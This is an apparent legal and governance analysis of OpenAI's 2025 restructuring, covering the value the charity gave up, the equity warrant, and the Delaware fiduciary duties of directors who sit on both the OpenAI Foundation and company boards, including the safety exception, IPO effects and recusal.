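Moelis, the investment bank that Jennings hired to analyze the transaction, was the most clearly independent adviser. Zeff (2025) noted in May, in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI's restructuring plan*, that the bank's evaluation could delay OpenAI's plans. Jennings wanted the charity to receive fair financial treatment, among other aims, so hiring Moelis was a safeguard. But Moelis worked for her, so its analysis does not show that the directors were well informed. When the Delaware Department of Justice announced her decision, it did not publish Moelis's conclusions or state that the price was fair.

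In the California agreement, Bonta accepted OpenAI's representation that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity (California Attorney General, 2025). Investment banks use similar words in fairness opinions, their formal assessments of a price, so one of the board's advisers may have provided such an opinion. Bonta said he was relying solely on OpenAI's information and representations, and he reserved all his rights, so he could reopen the matter if OpenAI had left out something important.

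In July 2026, coalition members Aguilar and Bracy wrote in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that no independent appraiser had confirmed the charity received fair value, and that a court or regulator could still require the company to hand over more stock. They did not mention Moelis, but they were right that the public has seen no independent confirmation. They also reported that Bonta's office had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI, without specifying its subject.

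### What the charity gave up

The charity's new 26% stake was worth about $130 billion. The interest it gave up is much harder to value. Under the old structure, the charity reportedly held about 2% of the equity, plus a right to all profits after investors and employees had reached their caps. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of those caps.

A made-up example shows why the caps matter. Suppose everyone with a cap would have reached it once the old company had paid out $3 trillion in total. The charity would have received 2% of that $3 trillion and all of any later payouts. The table compares this claim with a 26% stake. It leaves out the warrant, later share issues and the time it would take for the money to arrive.

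| Total paid out | Charity's share under the old claim | Charity's share with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $4 trillion | $1.06 trillion | $1.04 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $7.06 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the stock is worth far more to the charity than the old claim unless OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies in history, in which case it is worth far less. The higher the caps, the more valuable OpenAI would have to become before the old claim was worth more than the stock. Outsiders don't know the caps or OpenAI's financial projections, but the directors could get both. The duty of care therefore required them to estimate the old claim's value before giving it up.

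Some critics are sure that the charity lost a great deal of money. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* put the loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI might be worth to describe a future in which OpenAI is worth $30.9 trillion. Under the caps, nearly all of that would have gone to the charity, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion. These numbers depend heavily on how likely such a future is. Obsolete argued that investors must think it possible, or they would not have fought the caps.

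Altman gave a different explanation in May 2025, writing that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. If he was right, OpenAI would probably never have reached the caps, so the charity gave up little by removing them. But keeping them would also have cost investors little, so the board could have pushed harder to do so. The best reply is that investors wanted shares that were easy to understand and sell, and would pay extra for them even if the caps never took effect.

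Public Citizen proposed setting a minimum price by estimating what the company would be worth with the caps still in place and subtracting that from $500 billion. This measures what investors gained from the change, whereas the court in *Oberly* judged the price by the charity's alternatives. But no law forced OpenAI's charity to sell, so its directors could have demanded part of the investors' gain. Public Citizen's figure is therefore a good opening demand, but a Delaware court would probably not treat it as the legal minimum.

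The charity also gave up powers that are hard to price. Mowshowitz thought control alone should have earned it 20% to 40% of the company, according to Obsolete. That seems too high for this deal, because the charity kept the power to choose the company's directors and to halt a model's release. But it lost the power to manage the company directly and its sole authority to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not previously cover AGI. They now do, through 2032 (Fortune (2025)), and an independent panel must verify any declaration that OpenAI has achieved it. For a charity whose purpose is to make AGI benefit everyone, the AGI terms may have been a bigger concession than giving up the caps.

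In the board's favor, the Foundation can use stock much sooner than a right to profits above the caps, which might have paid nothing for decades, or nothing at all. Taylor testified in 2026 that the ability to sell equity had allowed the Foundation to finance work such as Alzheimer's research, Lopatto reported. A director could reasonably prefer money for medical research now to a larger but very uncertain sum later. But the old right would have paid most if AGI had made a few investors enormously rich, which is when the public would most need a share.

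According to Piedmont Exedra, Musk's expert witness David Schizer testified that the charity had given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it received. He was again assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their facts. A lawyer for Microsoft pointed out that the charity's stake was by then worth about $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more money if the board had done its job. He was right that a large sum can still be an unfair price. The stake's rise after the deal does not show that the price was fair either, because the charity's old claim would probably have gained value too. The exchange got little scrutiny at trial because the judge had told Musk's lawyers not to go into detail about it (Lopatto and Lawler 2026).

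### What the warrant rewards

The warrant restores some of what the charity lost when the restructuring removed the profit caps. The tenfold rise it requires would take average growth of about 17% a year for 15 years. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the Foundation could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if the company were worth $5 trillion. Outsiders could not check the reported value of those shares.

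Not For Private Gain's objection that the warrant favors speed over caution applies even to the safety committee's decisions about releasing models. That danger looks modest for now. By OpenAI's description, the payoff depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so the Foundation gains nothing extra by reaching the target early. Delaying a model for six months in 2026 would probably have little effect on the share price in 2040, unless the delay let a competitor take the market permanently. The pressure to release models quickly could become much stronger in the late 2030s if the price is just below the target.

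The warrant more clearly rewards risk. Suppose the company can choose between a safe strategy that will multiply its share price by eight and a gamble with an even chance of multiplying it by sixteen or wiping it out. The Foundation's ordinary shares have the same expected value either way. The warrant pays nothing under the safe strategy and may pay a great deal if the gamble succeeds, so it gives the Foundation a financial reason to gamble. If the gamble also puts the public at risk, the Foundation's financial interest conflicts with its mission.

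The old claim on profits above the caps had much the same flaw, because it too paid off mainly if OpenAI was extraordinarily successful. Critics who wanted to keep the caps cannot consistently object to the warrant on this ground alone, though the old claim had no 15-year deadline. The directors would not personally receive the warrant's proceeds, but they could persuade themselves that a risky decision served the mission because the money would pay for cures. The board could have avoided this problem by asking for more ordinary shares in place of the warrant, but the charity would then have received less if OpenAI had the extraordinary success the caps were meant for.

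## What directors have owed the Foundation and the company since October 2025

Directors who sit on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and the company had the same duty in both roles until 28 October 2025, but have had different duties since. They must still put the mission first when acting for the Foundation, but when acting for the company they must balance it against other interests, except on safety and security. The mission has the same wording for both organizations and is meant to benefit everyone. Foundation directors owe a duty to those beneficiaries, but under Delaware's statute company directors do not.

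### The Foundation seat

Under paragraph 5 of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's directors owe duties to the Foundation, the mission and the Foundation's "public beneficiaries", in accordance with Delaware law. They must act "in support and furtherance of the Mission" and with the loyalty and care that Delaware law requires. Paragraph 6 requires the board to ensure that the Foundation carries out the purpose in its certificate of incorporation.

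Delaware law already required most of this. Under *Oberly*, charity directors had a special duty to advance the charity's purpose, and paragraph 5 takes its standards of loyalty and care from Delaware law. The dispute about obedience matters less for OpenAI because paragraph 5 lists furthering the mission separately from loyalty and care. The attorney general can therefore insist that directors further the mission without deciding whether obedience is a separate duty. That question could still affect damages, because the Foundation signed the agreement and its directors did not sign as individuals.

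The agreement helps more with enforcement. Disputes under it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and it stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it. Bonta or a successor could ask that court to hold the Foundation to paragraph 5 as a promise, without first showing that California may police the directors of a Delaware charity. In paragraph 6, the Foundation also accepted that it holds charitable assets in California that benefit Californians, which the petitioners of April 2025 had to argue. But the agreement gives members of the public no right to sue, because its terms apply only to the two parties.

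Paragraph 3 does not plainly stop the directors from amending the Foundation's mission later, as they did in 2020, because it provides only that the mission remains the Foundation's "as of the Recapitalization". The duty to give 21 days' notice covers a change to the company's mission but does not mention the Foundation's. But the agreement also requires the two missions to be identical, so the Foundation could not properly change its own without changing the company's and giving notice. *Oberly* would also be an obstacle to any change that abandoned the original purpose.

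### Using the Foundation's powers

Foundation directors owe these duties whenever they use the Foundation's powers over the company. The Foundation chooses the company's directors, and the company needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, change its mission or governance guidelines, or issue most new stock that carries a vote on electing directors. The Foundation holds these rights through a special class of shares, Class N, which only its board can decide to give up. It can also require the company to supply staff, research and AI models free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides.

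A director may use any of these powers only for the mission. For example, she could not approve a merger between the company and a rival just because it would raise the value of the Foundation's shares. She would need a reason to think that the extra money, or the merger itself, would do more for humanity than the control the Foundation might lose. The Foundation cannot be the merger partner, because Delaware law bars a nonprofit without stockholders from merging with a PBC.

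Directors can also breach their duties by failing to use a power. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could intervene if Foundation directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission. The Sibley case supports this, since the trustees there were at fault mainly for doing nothing. But the business judgment rule protects a considered decision not to act, so a Foundation board that reviewed the company directors' records each year and chose to keep those directors would be fairly safe. The rule would not protect a board that never discussed the matter, because it would have made no decision.

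In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the Foundation's power to appoint company directors is limited because those directors owe the same balancing duty as any others. If that duty required them to favor profit in some situation, the Foundation could fire them, but their replacements would have to make the same choice. This limit seldom matters in practice, because Delaware's test is so lenient that a board can usually favor either profit or the mission. The Foundation cannot order a company director to put the mission first in everything, but it can appoint people who are inclined to, and a court would rarely stop them. The power to appoint therefore gives the Foundation more influence than the letter suggested, and Foundation directors have less excuse for appointing people who don't care much about the mission.

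Grants raise the same question of whose interest the money serves. Not For Private Gain (2026) approved of the Foundation's chosen fields, which include curing diseases and AI resilience, but criticized its pace. A private foundation with a stake worth close to $200 billion would have to pay out about 5% a year, or $10 billion, whereas the Foundation planned at least $1 billion. As a public charity, the Foundation has no such minimum, and a board that has only just begun hiring may reasonably want to spend slowly. That reason is weaker if the directors share Altman's view that OpenAI would have something he would call AGI by the end of 2026, and they would then have to explain why most of the money should wait.

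In two of the group's other examples, the Foundation may have paid expenses that the company would otherwise have covered. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft, by contrast, appeared to be contributing company money. The program may well suit the mission, but if the company would otherwise have paid, the Foundation's money has mostly benefited stockholders.

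OpenAI has also proposed that several AI companies each give the federal government 5% of their equity, without saying whose shares its own 5% would come from. If the Foundation still owned 26% and supplied the whole 5%, it would lose almost a fifth of its holding while other stockholders lost nothing. If the company issued new shares, every stockholder's percentage would shrink by a twentieth, leaving the Foundation with 24.7%. A Foundation director would probably struggle to justify supplying the whole 5%.

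### Nearly everything in one stock

The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act, a model law that Delaware, California and nearly every other state have adopted in some form, requires charities to diversify their investments unless they reasonably decide that special circumstances make not diversifying better for their purposes. A charity that kept almost all its money in one company's shares would therefore ordinarily look careless. The model law does not cover assets that a charity holds mainly to carry out its purpose, such as a museum's paintings.

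The Foundation's Class N shares probably belong with the paintings, because the Foundation controls the company through them. Its ordinary shares are harder to classify, because they are a source of money for grants but also help protect the company's directors from removal by other stockholders. If the Foundation sold half its ordinary shares, removing a director without its support would take about 77% of the other stockholders' votes, down from about 90%. But a Foundation director who wanted to keep all the ordinary shares would need a better argument than control, since the Class N shares would still let the Foundation choose every replacement.

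There is a good case for selling some of the shares. Selling a tenth of a $200 billion stake would raise $20 billion, enough for twenty years of grants at the planned rate, and would barely affect a removal vote. It would also protect the charity if an OpenAI model caused a disaster. The shares could collapse just when the Foundation most needed money to help repair the damage, but money in government bonds would still be available.

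The case for waiting is that the shares have risen a great deal and that buyers may be scarce. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the company was itself seeking up to $20 billion from investors. In September it wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. That cut lowers the value of a 26% stake by $39 billion, over 900 times what the Foundation gave away in 2025. These are only asking prices, but they show how much of the charity's wealth depends on what investors are willing to pay.

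If the Foundation sold a large part of its stake now, it would compete with the company for the same buyers. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and in that role they would have reason to oppose a sale. As Foundation directors, they may consider the company's need for money only as far as the mission depends on that money. Either selling or holding could be prudent, but the duty of care requires them to choose deliberately, with advice about the Foundation's needs, and to revisit the choice as the stake changes in value.

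### The company seat

*Public Benefit Corporations*, a part of Delaware's corporation law, sets the state's rules for the company's directors. Section 362 defines a public benefit corporation as a for-profit corporation that intends to produce a public benefit and to operate in "a responsible and sustainable manner". Section 365(a) requires the board to manage the business in a way that balances stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in its certificate of incorporation.

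For most PBCs, the affected people and the public benefit are easy to tell apart. A company that lends to foreign students might name education as its benefit and also have to consider its employees. OpenAI's public benefit is that AGI should benefit all of humanity, so the two overlap heavily, but they can diverge. A new data center might speed up medical research that helps people everywhere while raising electricity bills for its neighbors. Directors would have to consider the neighbors' interests separately, even if the project is good for humanity as a whole.

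The statute does not assign weights to the three interests. A director could let either the mission or profit decide nearly every close case and still say they had balanced the interests. OpenAI describes its PBC as "required to advance its stated mission", which is more than the statute requires. A board must take the mission seriously, but it may decide in a particular case that stockholders' interests matter more.

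Under section 365(b), the provisions that make a company a PBC do not give directors a duty to anyone because of that person's interest in the public benefit. This is the biggest difference between a seat on the company's board and one on the Foundation's. Someone who loses a job to an OpenAI product is one of the Foundation's public beneficiaries and probably one of the people the company materially affects. The company's directors must consider such people as a group, but that does not give them a duty to that individual. The rule is practical because a board that owed enforceable duties to all of humanity could be sued over every decision. But it also leaves other people to enforce the company's promise to the public.

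### How closely a court would look

Section 365(b) also provides that a director making a balancing decision satisfies her duties to the company and its stockholders if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve." The last condition is met if some sensible person might have agreed with the board, even if most would not have.

Delaware has had PBCs since 2013, but no court explained this test in a written decision until the Delaware Court of Chancery did so on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The dispute concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. It ran short of cash in early 2025 and borrowed from two existing lenders, who held $108.9 million of its debt and about 25% of its stock. The deal let them convert their debt into shares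 at $2.25 each, well below the price in the previous financing round (Morrison Foerster, 2026). They could end up with 85% of the company. A committee of independent directors approved the deal after hiring its own lawyers and a financial adviser, and other stockholders sued.

Under *Revlon*, a 1986 ruling, directors of an ordinary Delaware company that is selling control must seek the best price for stockholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that PBC directors do not owe this duty, because a duty to pursue price alone is inconsistent with a duty to balance. He left open whether courts should still examine such sales more closely than everyday decisions. He dismissed the case because the stockholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested and had not shown that it was uninformed. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) concludes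 that section 365(b) works as a statutory business judgment rule.

The ruling gives OpenAI's company directors considerable freedom to serve the mission. They could refuse a very high offer for the company from a buyer who planned to abandon the mission, as the charity's board refused Musk in February 2025. The Foundation could also refuse, but the company's board now has its own legal ground to do so.

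The same freedom protects directors who neglect the mission. The MPower stockholders had complained only that the committee did not look hard enough for a better price. Cook held that they had to show an unreasonable failure to become informed about all three interests. Morrison Foerster notes that this reasoning suggests a director could defend herself by showing that she had considered just one of the three. If later courts accept that, suits over a neglected public benefit will almost always fail, since nearly every board considers stockholders' financial interests. They probably should not accept it, because a director who knows about only one of the interests she has to balance is not well informed about the balance. The stockholders had barely mentioned MPower's public benefit, so a later judge could treat Cook's reasoning as a response to a badly drafted complaint.

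Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, expect PBC boards to have significant protection if they are disinterested, informed and have a rational purpose. Being disinterested may be the hardest of these conditions for OpenAI's board to meet, because most of the company's directors also serve the Foundation, which is the counterparty in some of the company's deals.

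Even a company director who fails the test would rarely have to pay damages. Under section 365(c), if she had no conflict of interest, her failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith under a clause protecting directors from damages, unless the certificate says otherwise. A Foundation director who unreasonably misreads the mission has no comparable statute to rely on, and under the Restatement's approach she may have been disloyal.

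### Who may sue the company's directors

Only stockholders may sue to enforce the balancing duty, and section 367 requires those who sue to own together at least 2% of the company's shares. That was $10 billion of stock at the closing valuation of $500 billion, and it would be $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion the company is now seeking. Microsoft could sue alone, but most employees and small investors would need a great many others to join them, and investors with that much stock do not usually sue to make a company less profitable. In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain observed that nobody had enforced a PBC's public benefit in any reported case. *Drakes Landing* did not change that, because the stockholders in that case wanted a better price.

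The Foundation also owns enough stock to sue. Its directors must use that right, like any other, for the mission, so in principle they could have a duty to sue the company's board for ignoring the public's interests. But they would be suing themselves, and they could replace the company's directors much more easily. The attorneys general own no stock, so they cannot sue under section 367, but they can ask why the Foundation's directors did nothing.

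PBC boards must report to stockholders on their public benefit at least every two years. The California agreement also requires the company to publish an annual report on its progress toward the mission. These reports will help outsiders more than section 367 does, provided they contain facts that outsiders could use against the board. The company had not published one by September 2026.

### The safety exception

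The company's certificate of incorporation requires its directors to consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise", according to paragraph 8 of the agreement with the California Attorney General. On these issues, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This restores, for safety and security, something close to the rule that covered the whole business before 2025. Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings secured the same commitment, and the first of her aims listed by the Delaware Department of Justice is to keep investors' money from diluting the mission.

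OpenAI needed to put this clause in the certificate because a policy or a promise could not have released directors from a statutory duty to balance. Paragraph 8 bases the clause on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which gives a company's board the power to manage it, except as the statute or the company's certificate otherwise provides. OpenAI used this exception to limit what its directors may consider when they exercise their powers, whereas companies mostly use it to move some of the board's powers to other people.

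A stockholder who lost money because of a safety decision might argue that the clause is invalid. Section 365(a) requires a PBC's board to balance competing interests and makes no exception for certificates that provide otherwise. Under section 361, the PBC rules override general corporation law, including section 141(a), where the two differ. OpenAI could answer that the duty to balance applies to the management of the business as a whole, and that giving the mission absolute priority on one kind of issue is a way to strike that balance. It could add that investors accepted shares under this certificate and that Delaware's attorney general demanded the clause. OpenAI's answer is the better one, but *Drakes Landing* did not involve a clause like this, so directors cannot be certain that a court would uphold it.

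The clause also lets directors consider financial losses that would affect the mission. If delaying a model's release by three months would cost the company $2 billion, a director may not count that as a loss to stockholders, but she may ask whether the company could still afford its safety research or whether a less careful competitor would take its place. These can be honest reasons, but directors could also use them as cover for a release they wanted anyway. The test is whether they have evidence that the mission would suffer. If their only evidence is a revenue forecast, they are probably weighing stockholders' losses, which the clause forbids.

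### What counts as safety and security

Neither agreement defines "safety and security", and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain wrote that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the term. Under paragraph 8, the term includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does in that role. The committee oversees safety and security practices in developing and deploying models, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on them. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

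The clause plainly covers some decisions, such as whether to release a model that could help someone build a weapon. It is less clear how it applies to the security team's budget, a contract with the Pentagon, or a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the clause covered every decision with some effect on safety, investors could fairly object that little would remain for directors to balance. But if it covered only the final vote on a release, directors could weigh profit at every earlier stage and be left to choose between a risky launch and an enormous loss.

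A sensible reading would cover any decision that could materially change the risk of serious harm from OpenAI's models, including decisions about training and testing them. That fits both the wording "in respect of" safety and security issues and the committee's authority over development as well as release. Since paragraph 8 covers all the committee's actions, the committee could also bring a doubtful case within the exception by taking it up. If it doesn't, the company's board has to classify the issue itself, and directors who want to consider profit have a reason to call it commercial.

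The Charter promises that OpenAI will stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. The California agreement makes the Charter the company's statement of how it will carry out the mission, but the promise is not in the company's certificate and does not bind its directors directly. OpenAI made the promise because it feared a race that would leave no time for safety precautions. That reason may make a decision to stop competing a safety issue, in which case the directors must ignore what stopping would cost investors. If it is a business decision, they may let that cost decide the matter.

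### Three decisions compared

The table applies both sets of duties to three decisions that OpenAI's directors might face.

| Decision | As a Foundation director | As a company director |
|---|---|---|
| Launching a routine product | Has no vote on the launch, but must consider acting if the company's products as a whole stop serving the mission | Balances profit, the people affected and the mission; a profitable product of modest public value is acceptable |
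| Lobbying on an AI bill | Has no vote on the lobbying, but must judge it by the mission alone and consider objecting or replacing company directors | Balances all three interests and may oppose a bill because of its cost, unless the bill counts as a safety and security issue |
| Delaying a risky model | Considers only the mission; the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release | Considers only the mission; stockholders' lost profits do not count |

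For a routine product, such as a better spreadsheet assistant, a director's duties to the Foundation and to the company seldom conflict. The revenue helps the company pursue the mission, customers get something useful, and few people are worse off. A Foundation director does not have to approve each launch, and would probably do harm by trying.

Delaying a risky model should not create conflicting duties for a director who sits on both boards either, because she must apply the same standard on each. She may still find it hard to ignore stockholders' interests if she considered them for the previous agenda item.

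A director's duties to the company and to the Foundation differ most on lobbying. Suppose a bill would make AI developers pay for outside safety audits, costing OpenAI $300 million a year. A company director could decide that the audits would do some good but not enough to justify the expense, and vote to oppose the bill. If she was informed and disinterested, a court would almost certainly leave that decision alone. As a Foundation director, she could consider the $300 million only if losing it would hinder the mission, which is unlikely at a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. She might then have to conclude that her vote as a company director had harmed the charity's purpose.

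In November 2025 Not For Private Gain regretted that the safety exception did not explicitly cover lobbying, but the exception could reasonably be read to cover some. A bill about audits of OpenAI's own models would directly affect how safely the company develops them, so it looks like a safety issue "related to the OpenAI enterprise". A bill about copyright or corporate tax doesn't look like a safety issue of that kind. The company's board could adopt this distinction without amending the certificate, and Foundation directors would have good reason to ask it to.

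### Selling shares to the public

The company has pushed back its plans for a public offering since June, when it filed its paperwork a week after Anthropic disclosed similar plans (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026). In early November Greg Brockman said that OpenAI expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December the expected date was the first half of 2027.

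The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen Delaware PBCs that trade publicly or plan to. If OpenAI listed its shares, its directors would have the same balancing duty, but far more people could enforce it. Once a company's shares trade on a national exchange, section 367 lets stockholders sue if they own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the minimum stake would fall from $25 billion to $2 million. A few pension funds or a group of wealthy critics could easily buy that much.

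Investors disappointed by the share price would probably bring most of these suits, which would make directors more nervous about putting the mission first. Public-interest groups could also use the lower minimum to argue that the board had neglected the mission. Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must generally have owned shares at the time of the conduct they challenge, so such a group would have to invest beforehand. Both would still face the test in section 365(b), which is lenient toward directors.

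Public stockholders would also be entitled to information. Companies that sell shares to the public must generally file their certificate of incorporation and their most important contracts. These would probably include the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, since investors would want to know who can stop the company from releasing its main product. The public could then learn what "safety and security" covers, at least in that contract.

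A public market would price the Foundation's shares every day, so its directors could no longer explain a concentrated holding by the lack of buyers. But securities law forbids trading on important information that the public does not have, and dual directors would often have some, such as the results of a worrying safety test. The Foundation would need to sell when its directors had no such information, or on a schedule it had fixed in advance.

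Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over the company's board and the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the offering. Under the California agreement, the Foundation keeps its power over the board as long as it holds its Class N shares, and a listing does not by itself end that power. If investors or their bankers press for weaker Class N rights, the change would need the Foundation's consent, and its directors would have to judge the request by the mission alone.

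## How conflicts between the two board seats are handled

If the company asked the Foundation to weaken its Class N rights before a public offering, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would also sit on the company's board. Delaware law lets people sit on both boards but does not reduce their duties to either. They must serve both organizations fully or stay out of the matter, and a deal is much safer if directors without a conflict approve it. Since September 2026, the Foundation has had two directors who are not on the company's board, the minimum that Delaware's statute accepts in this situation. All of the company's directors appear to sit on the Foundation's board.

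### The same duty twice

The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of an industrial company called UOP and wanted to buy the rest. Two Signal executives who sat on both boards used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, in which they concluded that UOP would be a good investment at any price up to $24 a share. UOP's other directors never saw the study, and UOP's board accepted $21. Another $3 a share would have brought UOP's outside stockholders about $17 million and cut Signal's expected return only from 15.7% to 15.5%.

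The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who sit on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owe their full duty to each company, with "no dilution" for holding two seats. The directors whom Signal, the parent, had on UOP's board abstained from the final vote, though the minutes recorded that they would have voted yes. The court still ruled against the deal because they had taken part in other ways and had not disclosed the study. It said shared directors must stay out of the matter entirely or, if nobody independent is negotiating, do what is best for both companies. It added that the outcome might have been different if UOP had appointed a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal.

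A dual director who learns the lowest price the Foundation would accept is in much the same position as Signal's two executives. She may not use that figure for the company. But she also owes the company a full duty, and if she helps it bargain while hiding the figure, she is withholding something her colleagues there would badly want to know. Her safest course is to stay out of both boards' meetings on the deal and leave the bargaining to people who owe a duty to only one side.

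Signal employed the two men, but *In re Trados* (2013) shows that owing a duty to someone else can be enough to create a conflict, apart from any pay. Trados made translation software, and its preferred stockholders, mainly investment funds, had a right to the first $57.9 million from any sale. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers took about $8 million through a bonus plan, the preferred stockholders took the remaining $52 million, and the ordinary stockholders got nothing. Travis Laster, the Delaware judge, found that six of the seven directors were not independent and disinterested. Three of the six had a conflict because they also owed duties to funds that held preferred stock.

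The Trados directors still won. They had paid almost no attention to the ordinary stockholders, but Laster found that the ordinary shares had been worth nothing before the sale, so paying nothing for them was fair. A conflict therefore subjects a deal to the entire fairness test, but the deal can still pass.

Laster also explained that a director with two seats has no conflict if the two sets of beneficiaries have the same interests. OpenAI could argue that the interests of its two organizations are always the same because they share a mission. That is a good argument about delaying a dangerous model, where both seats carry the same duty, but a poor one about share prices or contract terms, because most of what the Foundation loses in such a deal goes to investors with no charitable purpose.

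### Why a wholly owned subsidiary is different

Parent companies and their subsidiaries often share directors. This usually causes no trouble, because the parent typically owns all of the subsidiary and there are no other stockholders to harm. In *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's stockholders. Mozilla's directors can rely on this rule because its charity owns the whole company, but OpenAI's cannot because others own most of the company's stock.

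If the Foundation overpaid the company by $100 million in a deal, it would recover $26 million through the 26% stake it held at the closing, and the other stockholders would gain $74 million at the charity's expense. If the company overpaid the Foundation by the same amount, the other stockholders would lose $74 million. If the Foundation owned the whole company, there would be no other stockholders to gain or lose.

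Before October 2025, directors could treat OpenAI's subsidiary much like a wholly owned one, because investors had accepted that the mission came first. Sharing nearly the whole board was easier to defend then than it is now.

### What section 144 protects

Section 144 of Delaware's corporation statute covers deals between a corporation and any organization that shares one of its directors, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The section dates from 1967. For most of its history, if a deal met its conditions, nobody could undo the deal merely because a director had a conflict, but a court could still ask whether the directors had breached their duties. The legislature strengthened the section in March 2025, and meeting the conditions can now also stop a court from blocking a deal or awarding damages because of the conflict, according to Open Casebook.

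A deal qualifies if fully informed directors without a conflict approve it, if stockholders without a conflict approve it, or if it is fair. When most of the board has a conflict, the directors' approval counts only if it comes from a committee of at least two people, each of whom the board has found to be disinterested. The committee can approve the deal itself or recommend it to the full board.

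The original section 144 did not cover charities without stockholders, but the new one probably does, because the legislature added section 114 in 2010. *The 2010 Nonstock Amendments to Delaware's General Corporation Law* (2020) calls section 114 a "translator" provision. It applies the corporation statute to corporations without stock and replaces references to stockholders with references to members (Counsel Stack, *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations*, 2026). The legislature excluded many sections, but section 144 is not on the general list of exclusions in PocketLaw's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations*.

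Section 114 has a further list of exclusions for nonprofits, which appears to remove only the part of section 144 on approval by stockholders. The Foundation can therefore probably protect a deal by having disinterested directors approve it or by showing that it was fair. The exclusion makes sense because, under OpenAI's 2016 bylaws, the directors were the charity's only members, so the same people would have voted as members and as the board.

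Some deals made before the amendment can also qualify for the protection, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). That could help directors defend OpenAI's earlier dealings with its subsidiary, though the legislature excluded lawsuits already pending on 17 February 2025, including Musk's.

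Section 144 protects the Foundation's directors less than it protects business directors, because it would not block an attorney general's claim under *Oberly* that a deal clearly threatens the charity's purpose.

### Recusal in numbers

If every dual director left a meeting of the Foundation's board, too few people would remain to hold it. Recusal is simpler at most organizations, where one or two directors leave the room and the rest decide.

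OpenAI has not published the Foundation's current bylaws. The 2016 version in OpenAI's registration form limited the board to seven directors and set the quorum at a majority of the directors in office. The board has since exceeded that limit, so the members must have changed the bylaws, but the quorum rule may well still apply. The table applies it to each stage of the board's history since the recapitalization.

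| Date | Foundation directors | Without a company seat | Quorum | Dual directors needed for a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| After Summers left in November 2025 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| After Christiano joined in September 2026 | 11 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

The old bylaws partly solved the quorum problem by counting directors with a conflict towards the quorum, and section 144 has the same rule, as Counsel Stack shows. Four dual directors could therefore attend and be counted without voting. But under the 2016 bylaws, a resolution passed only if a majority of the directors present voted for it. With six directors present, it would need four votes, and the two Foundation-only directors could supply only two. If all four dual directors abstained, the resolution would fail even though both eligible voters supported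 it.

Changing the quorum would not help much. Delaware lets a charity's bylaws set the quorum as low as a third of the board, which is four of eleven directors. Only the certificate of incorporation can set it lower, and a certificate that let two directors bind a charity with an eleven-member board on any subject would create other problems.

A committee works better, because Kolter and Christiano could serve as one and decide most dealings with the company without any dual director taking part. The 2016 bylaws let the board create committees of one or more directors and give them nearly all of its powers, and the Delaware Code also allows committees of one. Kolter and Christiano would both have to agree on each decision, because a majority of two is two. But at least six directors would have to vote to set up the committee, so at least four dual directors would have to support giving up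 their own say.

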